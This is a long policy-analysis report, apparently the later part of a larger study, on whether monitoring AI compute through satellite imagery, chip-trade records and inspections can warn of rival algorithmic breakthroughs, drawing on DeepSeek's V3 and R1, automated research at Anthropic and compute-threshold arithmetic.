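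The data are too weak to decide between these accounts. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimates would be the same for any constant ratio, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. The assumption also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance and puts training compute on both sides of the second equation. The finding that researchers and compute are substitutes also depends on how compute prices are calculated, because another method lowers the elasticity of substitution from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

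Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, show that compute can matter a great deal even without a hard limit. Self-sustaining acceleration requires returns to research above 1, meaning that software efficiency more than doubles when research effort doubles. They guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If so, and if the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is exactly 1, a developer that can add only researchers gets a third of the usual returns, which pushes all the paper's central estimates of returns below 1.

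Their estimates of returns for OpenAI depend heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. Compute spending grew about 3.7× a year and staff about 2.3×, and they assumed software efficiency grew 3× a year. This gives returns of just under 1 when all inputs grow, and about 0.3 when compute is fixed. With Ho's later guess of 10× a year for software progress, the fixed-compute figure would be about 0.7. It would exceed 1 only if software improved more than about 30× a year, which is within Ho's 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

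Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much they discover. This would test step 2 far more directly than company accounts can, but no ordinary research group could afford frontier-sized budgets.

### AI researchers need chips too

Unlike human researchers, AI researchers need chips to think. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) models a developer with a fixed human staff and a fixed number of chips for running AI researchers. Progress depends on how many research tasks AI can do and how much work it does per chip. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the developer only divides the same chips among more tasks. If it becomes more efficient but still can't do some essential tasks, the human staff who do them slow the rest of the research.

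Tadepalli estimates that AI is learning new tasks fast enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but that efficiency gains are close to the minimum needed. Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the model requires at least 2 times. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 simulations covering the range of published estimates.

Tadepalli warns against treating that share as a probability. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for training or experiments, the two constraints behind steps 1 and 2. It therefore shows that runaway progress is plausible if neither constraint matters, but it can't show whether they matter.

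*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a rougher calculation from recent experience. Progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research effort by more than 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The company's engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. That estimate is very likely too high, according to the paper, and even so it amounts to only 9% a point. Reaching 15% would have required more than a ninefold increase over the same 16 points. The effect per point is probably rising, so the threshold could still be close.

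This calculation assumes that algorithms and training compute are interchangeable, as in the product model. In the ceiling model, the feedback would stop once algorithms outgrew the available compute, no matter how productive AI researchers became.

### Why past progress may be a poor guide

By Forethought's figures, efficiency would have improved only about half as fast if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This suggests that a developer with fixed compute would progress more slowly in the future.

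But Forethought points out that scale dependence also makes the past a less reliable guide to the future. It describes algorithms as lying in separate pools, each worth exploring only once training runs are large enough. As compute grows, new pools become worth exploring and the methods in them become easier to recognise.

The argument therefore depends on the level at which compute stops growing. A developer limited to 10¹⁸ FLOP would be searching a range that thousands of people have already explored. One that stopped at today's frontier of about 10²⁶ FLOP could search for methods that few people have had the compute to look for. Forethought suggests that a burst of AI-run research at 10³² FLOP might find many algorithms that are out of reach at 10²⁷. No one knows how much is left to find at any of these levels, so the argument could justify either a higher or a lower forecast.

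Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks earlier models of runaway progress used too low a rate of software efficiency improvement, at 3× a year. But the models also overestimated the contribution of research, because they didn't account for how much of that improvement came from larger training runs. Ho now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, but still possible. One possible route is better training data, such as new environments for reinforcement learning, which may depend less on scale.

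Ho gives about a 15% chance that automated research would produce a 100,000-fold gain in software within a year. In 2025, Forethought estimated a 10–40% chance of a gain that large without more hardware. Ho and Forethought disagree about how much compute limits research, but neither treats it as a dependable limit.

### How much research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

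To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and Slack messages and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how the company did the work in each category, and a separate Claude model rated how automated that work was. Tadepalli adds that Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time but published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the individual ratings.

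The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is strong evidence that a laboratory can expand its research labour quickly without hiring. It is much weaker evidence about how much compute research needs, because an experiment that Claude plans, launches and analyses on 1,000 chips counts as led by Claude but still takes 1,000 chips.

Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast, which is a smaller speedup than the figures might suggest. A shortage of compute for experiments could explain the gap, as could the time people spend checking Claude's work.

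Evidence about how well AI chooses experiments would be more useful, because researchers can make up for a lack of chips by choosing better experiments. In an Anthropic comparison cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 did so about half the time. This suggests AI could get more research out of the same cluster, though it doesn't show how many experiments the better decisions would save.

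AI systems that do research also compete with experiments for chips. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, and OpenAI hasn't said what it is now. Anthropic expects compute to remain important even if AI takes over the whole research process. The Decoder describes a scenario in which Anthropic's systems handle all of their own improvement and only compute limits the pace.

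### Faster research on existing clusters

A state that already has large clusters could speed up its research without adding chips. It could shift capacity from serving customers to running AI researchers, while leaving its compute for experiments unchanged. Serving customers and running AI researchers both consist largely of generating text, so the shift might have little effect on the number of chips in use or the power they draw.

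Suppose the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.83, and a state increases its research labour tenfold. By Forethought's formula, software progress would become 2.8 times as fast, so a year's worth of progress would take a little over four months. A rival that counted every chip correctly but projected the old rate of progress would lose most of the warning time it expected.

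Counting chips would still help observers if researchers and compute are complements, because the maximum speed of research would then be proportional to compute. Observers could work out which states could greatly accelerate their research, but would probably need information from inside a laboratory to know that an acceleration had begun.

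## What Chinese laboratories achieved with less compute

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese laboratories have therefore had fewer and weaker chips than their American rivals, and their record is the closest thing to a real-world test of steps 1 and 2. If the best methods help only in large training runs and take a lot of compute to find, these laboratories should have fallen further and further behind. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, which released V3, a general language model, in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, a month later.

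### What outsiders could have known beforehand

DeepSeek dates from 2023 and belongs to the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary on export controls, says that DeepSeek acquired a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls began. DeepSeek's own *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) presents V3 as a continuation of Fire-Flyer, a low-cost cluster design described in a 2024 paper.

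An A100 has about 0.3 times the capacity of an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to roughly 3,000 H100s. At 40% of its full rate, it could have done the arithmetic for V3 in about a month. Anyone who knew about those chips could have worked out that DeepSeek had enough compute for a run of that size.

Most of the methods were public too. The table draws on *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, and on Barnett's catalogue.

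| Method used in V3 or R1 | What it does | Earlier publication |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Reduces the memory a model needs for text it has already read | DeepSeek's paper on V2, 2024 |
| DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeek's version of mixture-of-experts | Used in V2, 2024 |
| 8-bit training | Speeds up arithmetic with less precise numbers | Other researchers, 2023 |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several tokens at once | Other researchers, 2024 |
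| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | Scores each attempt at a problem against the group's average | DeepSeek researchers, 2024 |
| A new way of balancing experts | Spreads tokens evenly without an extra training penalty | Presented as new in V3 |
| Reinforcement learning straight from the base model | Teaches long reasoning without worked examples | Presented as new in R1 |

DeepSeek still needed considerable engineering skill to make all this work together in one very large model. But a specialist who had read the V2 paper would have known V3's main ingredients months before its release.

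There were signs in Washington as well. The Cipher Brief cites reports that some Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024. It adds that Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, runs China's largest "computing voucher" programme, which reimburses AI developers up to about $34 million a year for compute. The programme would have given an analyst of Chinese industrial policy a reason to look at the city's start-ups.

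### V3's 2.788 million chip-hours

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 H800s. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The software and AI blogger Willison compared V3's chip-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model at the time. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought V3 looked like the stronger model, though it used about an eleventh of the compute.

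Nearly all of that difference comes from V3's design, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model that uses all of its parameters. The two companies trained on almost the same amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens. By the six-FLOP rule, training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3, again a ratio of 11. Each company got about a third of an H100's full rate out of its chips. DeepSeek's celebrated low-level software kept that rate up while training a much more complicated model, but it did not make the chips do more arithmetic per hour than Meta's.

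*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta chose a dense design over mixture-of-experts to make training as stable as possible. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post about efficiency trends, says Llama 3.1 405B is widely believed to have made up for inefficient methods with a lot of compute. V3 therefore looks more efficient compared with Llama 3.1 405B than it would compared with a model trained using better methods.

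The $5.6 million also covers only the final run. *DeepSeek*, a German news report from heise online, quotes the company's caveat that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure is also based on a rental price, which doesn't show what the chips cost to buy. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* repeats an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a mix of H100s, H800s and weaker H20s worth about $1 billion. If that is right, the V3 run used about 4% of them.

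Some people suspected that DeepSeek had also understated the training run itself. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calls this implausible, and the arithmetic supports that view. Running chips at a third of their full rate is ordinary for a large run, so DeepSeek would not have needed hidden chips to train V3 in the time it reported.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training the base version of V3 with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Over 10,400 training steps, the model produced about 5.3 million attempts, and its score on the 2024 AIME, the mathematics competition used to test s1, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 through a longer sequence of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, partly on examples that R1-Zero had written.

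DeepSeek later published the costs. R1-Zero took 512 H800s about eight days, and the reported total for the project was 147,000 chip-hours, worth $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the compute used to train V3, the model the project started from. The total excludes V3's training, preparatory trials on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model, and two approaches that DeepSeek abandoned. One scored each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer, and the other searched through possible solutions much as a chess program does.

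DeepSeek's reinforcement learning trials provide some of the best post-training evidence for step 2. DeepSeek first tried the method on a dense model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they got longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. A laboratory with only enough compute for the two smaller models might well have dropped the idea.

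Small models can also learn this way, though. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already specialised in mathematics, which then scored 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Within months others had done much better. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, lists a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that reached 56.4% by reinforcement learning from its base model, compared with 47.0% for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model. What the base model has already learned evidently matters as well as its size, and the compute needed to reproduce a discovery can drop quickly once people know that it works.

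### Did efficiency beat the controls?

One reading of these events is that a shortage of compute made DeepSeek inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued within days of R1's release that Chinese engineers, unable to rely on large amounts of compute, were finding efficient methods that American engineers had less reason to look for. The controls might therefore be speeding up Chinese AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) made a similar case more than a year later. It accepted that the controls limit Chinese compute, but pointed out that they had not stopped DeepSeek from releasing a competitive model at a much lower price.

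Amodei, who runs DeepSeek's competitor Anthropic and supports export controls, thinks V3 was roughly in line with the existing trend. He estimates that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the leading American models of the previous year by perhaps a factor of two in compute. V3 should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as those models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and even at $40 million it would have cost only seven times as much as V3. Amodei concludes that DeepSeek came close to American models 7–10 months older, for a good deal less money.

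The choice of baseline largely determines which reading looks right. Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3. A fourfold annual trend explains a saving of about 1.8× over that period, which leaves a factor of six unexplained. But Tian and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts could save more than 7× at 10²² FLOP, and more in larger runs, so the remainder is about what one would expect from a published method. The trend reading therefore fits the numbers better. On that reading, V3 is also evidence for step 1, because the method that saved the most compute saves more as scale increases.

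In any case, the export controls had barely begun to limit DeepSeek's access to computing power. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the rules of October 2022, and RAND points out that the chip matched the H100's performance. The Commerce Department banned it a year later. RAND rates the H20 as 6.7 times worse for computation. If DeepSeek had been limited to H20s, it would have needed nearly 14,000 of them to finish V3 in the same eight weeks. RAND also cites DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who has described the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint.

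RAND makes a good case that scarcity does not produce better research, since start-ups with little compute would otherwise lead the field. Researchers who are short of compute have a reason to look for ways to save it, but they can run fewer experiments to find them. When they publish their methods, companies with more chips can use them to train better models. Once both sides know a method, an observer can more reliably judge the difference between their models from the difference in their chips.

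### What kind of warning failed

Undercounted chips can't explain the surprise in Washington. Some officials may not have known about the 50,000 Hopper chips, but the older A100s were enough for a training run of V3's size.

V3's algorithm was not secret either. Langan Riekhof and Lin conclude that R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers, and that papers, patents and commercial activity had shown China's progress as it happened. They attribute the shock to too little contact between officials and the researchers who understood the field. According to The Cipher Brief, one cause is that American intelligence staff have to clear onerous bureaucratic hurdles before they contact American technology companies, because the agencies treat such contact as intelligence collection.

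The two accounts disagree about who was surprised. The Cipher Brief says that many of the leading American AI developers were, but Amodei writes that Anthropic took notice of V3 when it came out, a month before the stock market did.

Langan Riekhof and Lin also describe a failure of imagination among China watchers, who assumed that progress required the most advanced hardware and did not consider that engineers might tailor their software to the chips they had. This mistake about the link between compute and capability shows how step 1 can mislead an observer who takes it too literally. V3 needed a large training run, but a smaller one than Llama's, and someone who estimated capability from chips at Meta's rate would have underestimated DeepSeek by a factor of 11 in compute.

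R1 came closer to the kind of surprise that critics of compute monitoring worry about. Nobody watching data centres would have noticed 512 chips running for eight days. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that reasoning training worked but had kept its method secret, so the open questions were who would reproduce it and when. V3's release gave outsiders a strong base model to study, but only about a month before R1 appeared.

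All this is easier to see in hindsight. Many Chinese start-ups publish technical papers, and The Cipher Brief concedes that DeepSeek might have been very hard to pick out among them. Still, the information that would have helped most was in papers and released models, and a more accurate chip count would have added little.

### The record since R1

The controls have since had more time to take effect. Amodei expected them to widen the gap greatly in the next generation of clusters. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

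At the older estimate of 3× a year, algorithmic progress would make up for a tenfold gap in compute in about two years, and at Ho's newer guess of 10× a year, in one. Yet Axios reported in 2026 that Chinese models had closed in on American ones faster than intelligence agencies expected. Either Chinese laboratories use their compute unusually well or they have help that a comparison of budgets leaves out. This comparison also omits larger Chinese developers, such as Alibaba.

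Chinese laboratories can get help from foreign chips. Brookings pointed out that Chinese developers can often use computing power in other countries without possessing the chips themselves. Chatham House adds that smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets. It also notes that the Trump administration has relaxed the controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. If Chinese laboratories rely heavily on such chips, their progress depends more on compute than the controls would suggest, and anyone counting only the chips in known Chinese data centres would underestimate what the laboratories can train.

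Distillation may be another, though how much it has contributed is disputed. Reports that DeepSeek had distilled Western models were already circulating when R1 came out, and Amodei declined to take a position on them.

We can learn little from Chinese laboratories' record about how much compute it takes to find or use a new method if they owe most of their progress to distillation, because American companies supplied much of the compute by training the models that were distilled. If distillation played only a small part, efficient methods explain more of the progress, and a laboratory with modest compute could make a significant advance that outsiders didn't expect.

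The evidence on whether DeepSeek's early models relied on distillation from other companies' models is mixed. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but acknowledges that those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. For its experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it chose a version released before OpenAI's o1, so that the model could not have learned from o1's reasoning. The model's improvement is evidence that reinforcement learning works without a stronger reasoning model to copy, but it does not rule out distillation in DeepSeek's other models or at other companies.

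### Limits of the Chinese record

This evidence comes from only a handful of laboratories, all of which succeeded. For each success like DeepSeek, several other companies with similar chips and sensible ideas may have produced nothing notable. Looking only at the successes makes a shortage of compute seem less of a handicap than it is.

The laboratories also learned from one another and from American research. DeepSeek built on published work on the Transformer, mixture-of-experts and 8-bit training, and its rivals could then build on R1. This makes it very hard to say what any one laboratory could have discovered on its own with the compute it had. A country without access to others' papers, models and outputs would probably have needed far more experiments.

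Frontier runs have grown since 2024 as well. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 in eight weeks would need almost five years for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at the same rate. That small cluster was enough to come close to the frontier in 2024, but a laboratory limited to it today would be much further behind unless better methods made up the difference.

The most important fact for strategic warning is that all these companies want attention. DeepSeek published its methods, released its models' weights and let anyone use its chatbot, and officials were still surprised. A secret state programme would do none of this, but its researchers could still read other groups' papers and download their models. It could start from V3's published weights and repeat something like R1's training on 512 chips, without leaving a public record like the one in which analysts later found clues about DeepSeek.

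## What compute monitoring can and cannot observe

A secret programme can hide its papers and models, but it still needs buildings, electricity and chips. Step 3 is the claim that a rival can find these, and step 4 is the claim that the rival will learn enough from them in time to act. Without the other country's cooperation, a government relies mainly on images of the sites and what it knows about the chip trade. Inspectors, or reporting functions built into the chips, could reveal much more, but only if the other country agreed to them.

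### Satellite images and power

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group finds AI data centres and estimates their capacity. Analysts get leads from news reports, company announcements and building permits. They search satellite images for cooling equipment on or around a building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

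The cooling equipment is the most useful feature because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Analysts get from fans to chips in four steps:

1. They count the cooling units and measure the fans.
2. They estimate how much heat the units can remove, using the specifications of similar products.
3. They divide by an allowance for heat from other equipment, which gives the power available to the computers.
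4. They divide that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each implied 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI's analysis suggests its estimates of computer power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify equipment. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts for a single building, which they recognised as unrealistic. The fourth step usually involves a guess as well, because analysts must infer the type of chip from what the owner is likely to have bought.

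Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* applies the method to a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. Analysts could tell that the first building was running by June 2025 because moving fan blades leave coloured streaks in the images. Later they looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. By August 2026 they estimated the site's capacity at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts this at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site.

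Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of shell construction to full operation. This gives long notice of new capacity and is the strongest evidence for step 4. This evidence also does not depend on what companies choose to announce. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, with the companies' public statements and found that the images and statements did not always match.

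Coverage is much less complete than these examples suggest. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the sites it covers are in the United States. A government with its own satellites and a single country to watch should do better but would face some of the same difficulties. For example, standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

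Small sites are even harder to observe. The Federation of American Scientists limits its study mainly to sites of at least 50–100 MW, because smaller ones may be inside existing buildings or in cities. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, 50 MW would supply about 24,000 H100-equivalents. The 1,000 chips that could be used to confirm a new method in a month would need only about 2 MW.

### Chip sales and supply chains

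Analysts can use chip records to estimate a country's total compute without locating its data centers. They can add up legal imports and domestic production, but they have to estimate smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the chips smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The low end comes from indictments and investigative reporting. The median is about a third of all the compute in China, or eight times the capacity of Horinger.

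Smuggling alone makes China's total uncertain by nearly a factor of two. Epoch AI says the smuggled 290,000 it can document equal roughly a quarter of what China got from legal imports and its own factories, so the legal stock is about 1.2 million. Adding the low and high smuggling estimates gives totals of about 1.5 million and 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the country's total compute in two ways. The first counts every chip that China could have obtained, and the second works out how much compute it would need to train and serve its known models. The second estimate assumes a level of efficiency for those models, so it would be too high if Chinese laboratories had a much better method than analysts assumed. A persistent gap between the two estimates could therefore be a clue to a new algorithm. But an undercount of smuggled chips would produce the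 same gap, and some people inferred such an undercount when DeepSeek reported the low cost of V3.

Supply chains are more informative about the future. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which stores the model's data close to the processor, and China has very little of it. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Nvidia also gets nearly 3 times as much computation out of each gigabyte now, and will get 9 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. An observer can be fairly confident of a ceiling like this two years ahead, but no one can predict algorithmic progress with that much confidence.

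### Capacity, use and method

An estimate of a rival's capacity gives an upper limit on how much computation it could perform. If all of Horinger's chips ran training at 40% of their full rate, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks, or 10²⁷ in a year. No method would let the operator do more arithmetic than that.

The operator's effective compute is harder to estimate because it also depends on how efficient the operator's methods are. If they were three times as efficient as the observer assumed, a year's work at Horinger would be equivalent to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP using the assumed methods. That threefold error is larger than the typical error in a power estimate. More frequent or sharper images would improve the chip count but would not show how efficient the methods are.

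Images also don't show what the chips are being used for. Epoch AI points out that operators may use the sites in its database to experiment on, train or deploy models. Operators can also switch between these uses without any construction. The world's largest site has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging by its ratio to Horinger, and could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two and a half days. Even at Horinger, a five-week run could start and end between two of the seven high-resolution images that Epoch AI has of the site. More frequent images would not reveal the run either, because they would show the same fans turning before, during and after it.

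Observers sometimes do not know whose work a data centre is running. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of Colossus 1 in Memphis and Anthropic as its user, but the arrangement at many other sites is secret. A government that wanted to follow one laboratory's research would have to find out which parts of which data centres the laboratory rents, and these rental contracts can change much faster than the buildings themselves.

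Information about how chips are used tends to come from people. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. Sources familiar with the plan say that the chips are for serving users and that DeepSeek currently has no plans to train on them. An analyst could not have learned this from even perfect images of the site, and could not detect a later change in DeepSeek's plans from them either.

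A breakthrough would produce a visible sign if using it required more chips than the rival already had. This is more likely when gains depend on scale, because the laboratory then has more reason to expand. But every leading laboratory is expanding anyway. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A new building is therefore weak evidence of a breakthrough, and an observer would need to see growth well above the trend before drawing any conclusion about algorithms. A large run also may not require a large site, because distributed training can spread one run over several locations.

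Outside monitors can estimate the maximum size of a rival's training runs without detecting when the rival has found a better way to use its compute.

### Inspections and reporting by the chips

Inspectors could close some of this gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of confirming where chips are. Physical inspections could begin immediately but require access to the data centres. Chips could instead prove their location remotely, but this requires mechanisms on the chips. The United Nations brief on verification calls such changes to chip design "hardware-enabled mechanisms" and treats them as a complement or alternative to controlling where chips go.

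Knowing where chips are shows only how much computing capacity is available. To learn how the chips are used, an inspector needs records showing how many operations each job performed, on which chips, and whether it was training a model or answering users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses limits on pre-training compute as a stand-in for safety, which is harder to check. This is practical, but a limit on pre-training does not cover a laboratory that greatly improves an existing model through post-training.

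According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, checking only a model's total training FLOP, or only how compute is split between training and serving, would probably not be enough. Algorithmic progress is one reason to agree, because two runs with the same total can produce very different models. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from serving.

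To learn about methods, an inspector would have to go further and read training code, audit logs or interview researchers. The inspector would probably notice a breakthrough, but their government would then also learn how it works. A laboratory has good reason to refuse such inspections, because an inspector could remember any method simple enough to leak in a phone call. Much of the technical research on verification tries to avoid this problem by confirming facts about a workload without exposing its contents. But the better such a system protects secrets, the less it can reveal about a new algorithm.

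Some schemes also deliberately exempt small projects, covering only the use of thousands of chips for months at a time. This makes them less intrusive and more acceptable to the companies involved, but they miss most of the experiments that lead to new methods, including any that fit on eight chips.

Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, is optimistic that governments could verify many kinds of agreement and argues that research now would make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security. Harack also expects technical and political barriers in some areas, and considers AI in mobile devices such as weapons the hardest case. Such verification does not help a government whose rival has not agreed to inspections, as is now the case for both the United States and China.

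### How long a compute threshold stays informative

Under many proposals, governments would monitor only training runs that use more than a threshold amount of compute. As methods improve, the compute needed to produce a dangerous capability can fall below that threshold.

Suppose that a capability needs a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today. If methods improve by a factor of g each year, the compute it needs after t years is 10²⁶ / gᵗ. The time until it needs only 10²⁴ FLOP is then:

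t = log(100) / log(g)

The table shows this for three rates of progress, along with the times for a higher and a lower threshold. The 10× rate is Ho's recent guess, which includes post-training, and the 3× rate is close to the older estimate from published language models. The 1.57× rate comes from the experiment that varied training recipes and data in small runs. The second column shows how many H100s could complete the run in a month at 40% of their full speed.

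| Threshold | H100s needed for a month | At 10× a year | At 3× a year | At 1.57× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 1 year | 2.1 years | 5 years |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 2 years | 4.2 years | 10 years |
| 10²³ FLOP | 100 | 3 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |

At the fastest rate of algorithmic progress, an agreement with a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop covering today's frontier capabilities within two years, which is less time than the agreement may take to negotiate. At the slowest rate, it would cover them for a decade. Uncertainty about algorithmic progress matters more than the choice of threshold, because going from the fastest rate to the slowest would extend coverage by more than lowering the threshold a hundredfold at the fastest rate.

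These times are calculated as if a gain were the same at every scale. If gains grow with scale, a forecaster who measures progress on frontier runs will overestimate how much it has helped smaller ones. In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, for example, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM rises with the Transformer's compute to the power 0.39, so a run with a hundredth of the compute gets a gain about six times smaller. If new methods followed the same pattern, by the time they gave a 100× gain at 10²⁶ FLOP, they would give a run at 10²⁴ only about 17×, which is less than the 100× it needs.

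To give a 100× efficiency gain at 10²⁴ FLOP, the methods would have to give about 600× at 10²⁶. Reaching 600× takes 2.8 years instead of 2 at 10× a year, and 5.8 years instead of 4.2 at 3× a year. This correction doesn't apply to the 1.57× rate, which researchers measured on runs much smaller than 10²⁴ FLOP. It is probably too large for the other two rates, because most improvements since the Transformer have depended much less on scale. Scale dependence therefore keeps a threshold useful for perhaps a year or two longer, and only for capabilities that a laboratory can't get with less compute by distilling someone else's model.

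Governments could lower the threshold as methods improve, but they would then have more training runs to monitor. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models above any fixed threshold will grow at an accelerating rate as investment rises, and lowering the threshold would add to that number. Eventually the threshold would cover ordinary commercial and academic projects, making it hard to pick out the runs that matter.

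### Hidden projects under an agreement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much compute a country could hide despite agreeing to inspections. Its 2026 scenario, *Plan A*, describes a deal in which the United States and China move nearly all their AI chips into data centres that each side can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, summarises how the two governments would find the chips. Most are in sites that are too large and use too much power to hide, and customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC lead to others. In the scenario, the governments locate about 98.5% of existing chips this way.

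The project's other figures for hidden compute look quite different from the remaining 1.5%. The table compares them, using the project's assumption that there will be about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029.

| Figure | What it describes | Approximate H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Chips that the two governments fail to locate | 3 million | 1.5% |
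| 0.1–1.4% | 80% interval for what China could divert without clear evidence reaching the United States | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1–1.4% |
| 1.5 million | Median size of a hidden project, before allowing for later detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
| 500,000 | Size assumed in the branch of the scenario about a Chinese hidden project | 500,000 | 0.25% |

The figures are compatible. The 0.1–1.4% interval comes from the scenario's supplement on covert projects and is based on the assumptions that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States enforces its side competently. The 1.5% is a cautious round number just above the top of that range. The 1.5 million and 500,000 figures both fall inside the range, with 1.5 million as the central estimate and 500,000 as the assumption for one story. The shares are approximate because the world might have more than 200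 million chips when the deal begins. In one passage, Astral Codex Ten also applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, which would make the hidden stock much smaller. It is safer to read the 98.5% as a share of the world total, because the supplement's interval refers to that total.

For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled into China through 2025 is above 500,000. Many of those chips are probably in commercial data centres that inspectors would find, so they don't already amount to a hidden project. But the comparison shows that *Plan A* relies heavily on both governments opening their records. Without that cooperation, outsiders are unsure about a third of China's compute, while the scenario works only if they are unsure about no more than a percent or so of the world's.

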